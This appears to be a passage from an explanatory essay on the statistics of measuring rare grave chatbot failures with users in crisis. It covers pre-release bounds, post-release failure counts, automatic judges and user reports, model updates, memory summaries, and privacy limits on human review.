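| Splitting estimates a rate of 1 in 50,000 for users in a crisis | 0.4 to 3.6 | The score used for splitting rises before most failures |
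| A live monitor stops 80% of planted failures | 0.08 to 0.7 | The monitor stops real failures equally often |

For the second row, suppose earlier logs show that 2% of long conversations, or 40,000 a month, involve someone in a crisis. A bound of 1 in 2,000 allows up to 20 failures among them. If the risk for everyone else is at most a hundredth as high, the other 1.96 million conversations add at most about 10. Without that assumption, those conversations could still contain 980 failures, so the second test would hardly change the total.

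In the third row, a rate of 1 in 50,000 gives 0.8 failures a month among users in a crisis. If other users face exactly a hundredth of that risk, they add another 0.4. The range allows for a threefold error in either direction. The monitor then prevents four in five of the remaining failures.

The final range is comfortably below two failures a month, but it isn't a 95% interval, since it depends on assumptions that the tests didn't check. If the risk for other users were a tenth of the risk in a crisis instead of a hundredth, the range would be 0.3 to 2.8 failures a month. We can't tell from the 6,000 ordinary conversations which figure is right. The monitor might also miss the same problems that the model misses, particularly if the developer trained both on the same examples. I would accept the table as a reason for a cautious first release, but not as proof that the service meets its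 target.

Releasing the model to 1% of users would provide about 20,000 real conversations in a month and replace some of these assumptions with evidence. If a complete check found no failures, the bound would fall to about 1 in 6,700, or 300 failures a month at full scale. But if the true rate were 1 in 2,000, about ten of those conversations would fail and harm real people. This is a reason to complete the cheaper tests first, then start with a small release and watch it closely.

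### Counting failures after release

Suppose the service releases the model to everyone and confirms three grave failures among the first two million conversations. If it missed none, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.3 to 4.4 per million. The target of one per million is well inside this interval. A service that exactly met its target would have three or more failures in 32% of months with two million conversations.

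The same three failures are much stronger evidence against the forecast. Even at the forecast's upper end of 0.7 failures a month, three or more would occur in only about 3% of months. So at least one assumption in the table is probably wrong, and the transcripts may show which one. If two of the failures involved people who showed no sign of a crisis, the testers probably underestimated the risk to such users. If the monitor gave its highest warning each time and the software failed to act on it, the fault may be much easier to fix.

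The service should decide in advance how many failures in a month would lead it to withdraw the model. At the target rate, six or more failures would occur in fewer than 2% of months, so six is a reasonable threshold for concluding that the rate is too high. A smaller excess takes longer to detect. If the service continued to confirm three failures a month for a year, the total of 36 would give an interval of about 1.05 to 2.1 per million, which is entirely above the target. The service shouldn't wait for that result to fix the causes of individual failures.

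Random audits add little to the count. If people read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations, they have about a 0.3% chance of seeing any of the three failures. But the same audit can check the assumptions behind the forecast. For example, if 2% of conversations involve a crisis, the audit can measure that share to within about 0.6 percentage points. If the share were 6%, the service would know its forecast was too low before it had counted many failures. The audit can also show whether real conversations are longer than those in the test.

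Most confirmed failures will come from an automatic judge that reads every conversation. At 99.9% specificity, it would wrongly flag about 2,000 of the two million, which would take people 333 hours to read at ten minutes each. At 99%, reading the false alarms would take about 20 full-time reviewers. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the few people who search ChatGPT's millions of messages for disturbing content are falling behind.

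User reports can also reveal failures, although many users who have adopted a delusion won't complain. The overlap between reports and automatic flags helps estimate how many failures both have missed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose that in a year the judge's flags lead to 30 confirmed failures and user reports lead to eight, six of which the judge had also flagged. The judge therefore caught 75% of the reported failures. If it caught the same share of all failures, there were about 40 in total. The flags and reports together found 32 different failures, so about eight remain undetected.

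This calculation assumes that a failure's chance of being reported is unrelated to its chance of being flagged. But users are probably more likely to report an obvious failure, and the judge is probably more likely to flag it, so the true total is probably higher than 40. A delusion that neither the user nor the judge recognizes will not appear in either list. The estimate is also very uncertain because it relies on only eight reports. It is most useful as a warning that the judge is missing many failures, for example if it had flagged only two of the eight.

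### When the model changes

A count of failures applies to one version of the model and its safeguards, so an average over several versions may not describe any of them. The comparison table in OpenAI's August card shows how quickly versions can change. On the self-harm conversations with adversarial simulated users, GPT-5.5 Instant had a failure rate of 16.1% per message. The rate was 14.8% for its May update, 3.3% for its June update, and 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August.

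Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a service can collect about each version of its model. Showing that a version meets a target of one failure in a million conversations takes about three million conversations, even if no failures occur. A service with two million conversations a month needs six weeks to reach that number, so if it changes its model every month, it will never directly show that any one version meets the target. It can combine the counts from several versions only by assuming that they have similar failure rates.

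Counts of grave failures are also slow to reveal a bad update. If an update tripled the rate from one to three per million, the service would expect six failures in the next month but have a 45% chance of seeing fewer than six, its threshold. It should rerun a fixed set of hard conversations on every version and track milder failures in real traffic, because these are common enough to show a change within days. If results worsen on the hard conversations but not in real traffic, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, the service has a reason to investigate before the next update.

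Changes to the system prompt count as updates too. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic added instructions to the Claude.ai prompt to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective. The large difference between the model's API and Claude.ai scores suggests that a few sentences in a prompt could matter as much as a new model. Published results also go out of date quickly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the next models on 9 November, so the September figures already describe an older version.

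### Memory across conversations

Memory makes it harder to decide where one conversation ends and another begins. OpenAI's safety summaries are short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, they improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no baseline for these figures or for the single-conversation ones.

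To test such a system, the tester has to run a series of conversations with the same simulated user and include some warning signs only in the earlier ones. The summaries also need checking. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. If the scale starts at 1, as many as 16% of the summaries could have scored 1 with that average. A false note that someone had threatened a colleague could affect every conversation in which the model uses it, so the share of badly wrong summaries would be more informative than the average.

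After release, a service that keeps memories between conversations should report failures per user as well as per conversation. Suppose the two million conversations came from 200,000 people, and all three failures happened to one man on successive nights because the model kept using the same faulty memory. Because the failures share a cause, they amount to one piece of evidence rather than three. The rate of affected users is 1 in 200,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 8 million to 1 in 36,000.

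### Privacy and human review

People tell chatbots things they haven't told anyone else, and most of the conversations reviewers would read are false alarms. A service that reads everything might find more failures, but it might also drive away the users who most need a safe response. Under a compromise OpenAI described in 2025, when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews the conversation and may refer an imminent threat to the police. At the time, OpenAI didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

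Privacy limits can bias the count as well as reduce it. If a fifth of conversations are closed to review, three failures found in two million conversations are three in the 1.6 million that could be checked. People may also choose private settings precisely when they discuss dangerous subjects. Deleting logs after 30 days protects users but prevents reviewers from confirming a report that arrives three months later. A service should publish the share of conversations it could not check and how long it keeps them.

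Having a model read the conversations instead of a person protects privacy much better, but it brings back false alarms. If the model raises 2,000 false alarms and catches three real failures, people must read nearly all the flagged transcripts to get a reliable count. If the service's rules let them read only a random tenth, they have a 73% chance of missing all three failures. Reviewers could read the highest-scoring conversations first, with names and other identifying details removed, or the service could ask users for permission to read the rest. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the service should report how many it asked and how many agreed.
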